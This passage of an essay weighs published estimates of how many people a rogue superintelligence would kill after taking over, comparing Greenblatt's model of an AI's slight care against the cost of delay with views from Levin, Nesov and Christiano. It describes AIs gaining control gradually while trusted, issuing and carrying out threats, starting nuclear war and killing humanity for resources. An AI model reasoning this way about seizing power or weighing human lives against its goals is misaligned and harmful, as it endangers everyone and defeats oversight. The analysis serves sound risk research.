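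The coup comparison is weak for these reasons, but Greenblatt has a better argument about timing. An AI that kills many people early invites a desperate response, and could do better by slowly gaining control while people still trust it. By the time it could safely kill everyone, it might have little to gain from doing so. In his reading of *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast, killing people at the end hardly affects the AIs' chances of success.

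An AI might also start a nuclear war, which would hurt people more than machines. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear war would kill fewer than a quarter of humanity, though even a quarter is two billion people. The commenter who raised the danger then admitted that his own, higher figure was probably out of date. Greenblatt also notes that having many rogue AIs in different situations makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from mass killing.

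A race between AIs also raises c. In the earlier example, one AI paused for a month and lost a third of its eventual share. If both AIs paused, their shares wouldn't change, and each would lose only about a hundred-billionth of the reachable universe. The danger is that neither can trust the other to wait. Superintelligences might solve this by inspecting each other's code, but they would have to do it before their factories made Earth unlivable. Christiano also worries about weaker AIs that threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threats.

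### Patience, distraction and distortion

Impatience also raises c, and even slight impatience can be enough to make the AI reject a delay. If it discounts the future at a rate r per year, a month's delay reduces the value of its plans by a fraction of about r/12. An AI with a weight of a billionth would accept the delay only if r were below 0.0000012 per cent. Such an AI would value an event 58 million years from now at least half as much as the same event today.

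Greenblatt argues that impatient AIs have less to gain from taking over, and this holds for an AI that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year. But an AI that discounts it at a thousandth of a per cent a year would want power almost as much as a perfectly patient one, and a month's delay would still outweigh its slight care many times over. So Greenblatt's 20 per cent looks low to me for AIs that give this care a weight close to a billionth, unless AIs usually have no preference at all for sooner over later.

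An AI could also care enough but never act on it. People and organisations rarely pursue very small goals well when those goals are unrelated to the rest of their work. A company might sincerely prefer not to disturb a rare beetle but give nobody the task of checking for beetles. Such an AI would make decisions as if w were zero, even if it would give a higher value when asked. Greenblatt thinks this is plausible but unlikely, since an AI that rebuilds a planet would have planned in great detail.

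Competition could remove w over time by favouring AIs that lack it. But kindness puts an AI at a disadvantage only to the extent that it slows the AI's growth. Suppose kind AIs lose a billionth of their growth each time their industry doubles. After a hundred doublings, they would be only about a ten-millionth smaller than their rivals, so competition would hardly affect them. If they instead paused ten times for a month, and their rivals doubled during each pause, they would end up at less than a thousandth of their rivals' size.

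If the AI postponed kindness until after it had won, it would keep its wish to give people galaxies in the distant future, but it wouldn't save people who needed it to slow down in its first year, when its factories were still on Earth.

The AI might also prefer edited humans to the originals, a separate motive that can kill people however small c is. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies argues against treating an AI's care as a single quantity that developers have raised slightly. Its example is a superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty. Such an AI might make people live the same "best" day forever. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect this exact mistake, because anyone skilled enough to get everything else right could probably fix it.

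One commenter on Greenblatt's notes asked why an AI that acted on slight motives would act only on the one we want. It could just as well slightly want to make Earth beautiful or fill it with law-abiding people. Greenblatt replied that an AI could do what it liked with Earth and still keep people alive somewhere else. This answers the wish for a beautiful planet well, but the wish for law-abiding people would be harder to satisfy without changing them.

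Greenblatt also thinks an AI that reflected on a specific wish to harm the people now alive would probably replace it with something more general. If so, reflection might also remove a specific wish to protect them, so he can't rely on reflection to remove only the bad motives.

### Peaches and apples

The most important objection to the 85 per cent estimate is that an AI that cares slightly about humans may still give them nothing. A commenter on the notes values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, so he buys only peaches rather than spending 1 per cent of his fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that likes humans a hundredth as much as whatever else it could do with a galaxy will give them no galaxies, rather than a hundredth of them, unless it has diminishing returns or likes variety.

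He adds a toy model. An AI goes through the galaxies one at a time and replaces each with something, and one option is "a preserved Earth". It chooses at random, but prefers options it values more. The probability of each option is

**P(option) = e^(value of the option) / sum of e^(value) over all the options**

Suppose this gives the preserved Earth one chance in a thousand. With four billion galaxies, the AI would preserve about four million Earths. But suppose that each replacement takes ten steps, and that the AI chooses afresh at every step. It then preserves an Earth only if it makes the same unlikely choice ten times in a row, which has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, so it would almost certainly preserve none across all four billion galaxies.

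The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the AI choosing afresh at every step. If it sticks to its first choice, the probability stays at one in a thousand however long the plan is. An AI that kept choosing afresh would also be bad at carrying out any other long plan. If it had a 99 per cent chance of staying with its favourite plan at each step, it would have less than one chance in 20,000 of getting through a thousand steps without a lapse. A superintelligence has to be more consistent than that, so the toy model is a poor reason to expect slight care to disappear. It does show that an AI's choice in a quick answer may be an unreliable guide to what it does over a long project.

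The fruit example is much stronger. If an AI values each of the four billion galaxies within its reach equally, a weight of a billionth means it values humans as much as four galaxies, which few people would call slight. An AI that valued humanity as much as everything else it could make out of Earth would seem enormously devoted while Earth was all it had. But once it could reach the stars, it would lose several billion of them by taking the month needed to keep people alive, and it would no longer be willing to wait.

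Greenblatt replied that he wasn't assuming diminishing returns. He defines slight care as being willing to spend a billionth of one's resources on something, even after learning how enormous those resources are. He accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would let people die. But he thinks other kinds of caring are natural, and that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The commenter said this described humans, and minds made of many competing parts, better than it described a typical AI trained by reward.

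Another reader estimated how much computing power an AI would lose by leaving people the matter that supports them. If an ideal computer does 10³⁵ operations per second per kilogram, and each person needs 8,000 kilograms of matter to live comfortably, then supporting one person for one second uses up about 10³⁹ operations. By his estimate, today's computers would together need about three billion years to do that many. He concluded that no AI would keep people in their bodies. Yet 8,000 kilograms for each of eight billion people is only about a hundred-billionth of Earth's mass. Whether the AI would object to the loss depends on whether it cares about the absolute amount or the share.

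So the commenter has shown that Greenblatt's 85 per cent figure depends on a particular kind of care, one that grows with the AI's wealth or works like a rule against killing. He hasn't shown that slight care can't save people. Language models' refusals to harm people are some evidence for such rules, but nobody knows whether the rules would last in an AI that could reach other galaxies.

### Everyone or hardly anyone

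In his 2023 reply to Soares, Christiano said that a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but that the probability was more like 50 per cent than 99. This is the chance that billions die, whereas Greenblatt's 50 per cent is the average share of the population that would die. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), Christiano expects humans to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better alignment, and writes that "most people could die" as a result. He estimates the overall risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three.

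John Clark Levin, who answered Greenblatt in 2026, thinks that a superintelligence would probably kill either nearly everyone or hardly anyone. Counting futures with and without a takeover, he gives a 29 per cent chance that humanity goes extinct or survives only as a tiny remnant in a kind of zoo, an 8 per cent chance that between 1 and 99 per cent of people die, and a 63 per cent chance that fewer than 1 per cent die. He puts expected deaths after a takeover at about 89 per cent of people. One way to get this number is to assume that a takeover happens in all of the first two groups and none of the third, and that half of humanity dies in the second, which gives (29 + 4) / 37 ≈ 0.89.

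Levin thinks people would fight back if an AI's factories were boiling the oceans, and the AI would then either lose or have a reason to exterminate them. In the terms used here, resistance raises c. For billions to die and the rest to survive, the AI would have to care enough to avoid killing everyone but not enough to avoid killing billions, and Levin thinks few AIs would fall in that range. He also expects deaths to rise suddenly once defences fail, as they do when an epidemic overwhelms hospitals.

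Levin compares this with airliner accidents. Roughly half of fatal accidents kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill something like 35 or 50 per cent. But everyone on an aircraft is in the same crash, while humanity is spread over a planet. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people and then receded. Levin could reply that an AI, unlike a plague, might hunt down survivors. This reply is strong if the AI wants everybody dead, but weaker if it already controls everything and has no reason to fear people in shelters. Greenblatt's estimate includes many AIs of the second kind, which explains much of the difference between his estimate and Levin's.

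Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate so carefully. When today's AIs defy people, he says, they are usually hallucinating or have slipped into a malicious character. An AI in that state might kill everyone even if it lost a great deal by it, so comparing w with c wouldn't predict its behavior. Greenblatt assumes that developers would remove most obvious irrationality by selecting for capable AIs.

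### Alive in a small part of the universe

Vladimir Nesov expects people to survive an AI takeover but never regain power. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he imagines humans discovering a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't want the octopuses to die out or suffer if preventing it were trivially easy and completely safe. He thinks training on human writing might give AIs at least this much concern for us, and acknowledges that his argument fails if it doesn't.

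Nesov also thinks the survivors could live well, because a mature superintelligence, unlike a farmer with animals, would have no use for humans and so no reason to mistreat them. If it gave humanity the Sun, each of eight billion people would have more than 2,000 times as much power as all of humanity uses now. Redwood Research likewise considers a whole star a negligible gift compared with the delay at the start.

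An AI could keep people alive but give them almost nothing across a wide range of weights it might place on them. A patient AI with no rivals would spare people at a weight of about a hundred-billionth, but it would have to care roughly a billion times as much to give them even 1 per cent of the universe. A commenter called this outcome fragile, because an AI that valued people slightly less would let them die and one that valued them slightly more would share power, but the gap between those two points is wider than he suggests.

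Another reader objected that an AI in a hurry might use up the living world first. Nesov conceded that a stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives, using AIs that pretend to be human to raise the first generation. He says this would preserve humanity's future, though it "kills the presently living humans".

Nesov considers even comfortable survival a great loss, because people would have one star out of roughly 4 × 10²⁰, which would limit how far any of them could develop and how long their civilisation could last. Yudkowsky and Soares think even that outcome is unlikely, but Soares told Greenblatt that they agreed on the main point, that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and leave humans as something like zoo animals at best.

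The forecasters think their disagreement should change little in practice. Greenblatt says that on most people's views it shouldn't matter much whether a takeover would kill 25 per cent of people or 90 per cent. Christiano considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 per cent, and Levin agrees that the exact figure shouldn't affect what most people do. If Christiano's 15 per cent risk over three years is a risk of takeover, Greenblatt's estimate implies about 600 million expected deaths and Levin's about 1.1 billion. Either number would justify an enormous effort to prevent a takeover.

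The conditional figures help in interpreting public forecasts of extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent, a figure that isn't conditional on takeover. If only a takeover could cause extinction, someone who accepted Greenblatt's 25 per cent would have to put the chance of a takeover at over 40 per cent to match Hubinger's estimate. Someone who thought takeovers nearly always killed everyone would have to put it at only a little over 10 per cent.

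The estimates also matter to anyone who wants to save lives but can't prevent a takeover. Greenblatt points out that some measures might reduce the killing during a takeover even if AIs still ended up in charge. The estimates also affect what campaigners can honestly say. The commenter who told Soares how much most people care about their families added that campaigners shouldn't say everyone will die unless they believe it, just as climate activists shouldn't claim that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone on Earth.
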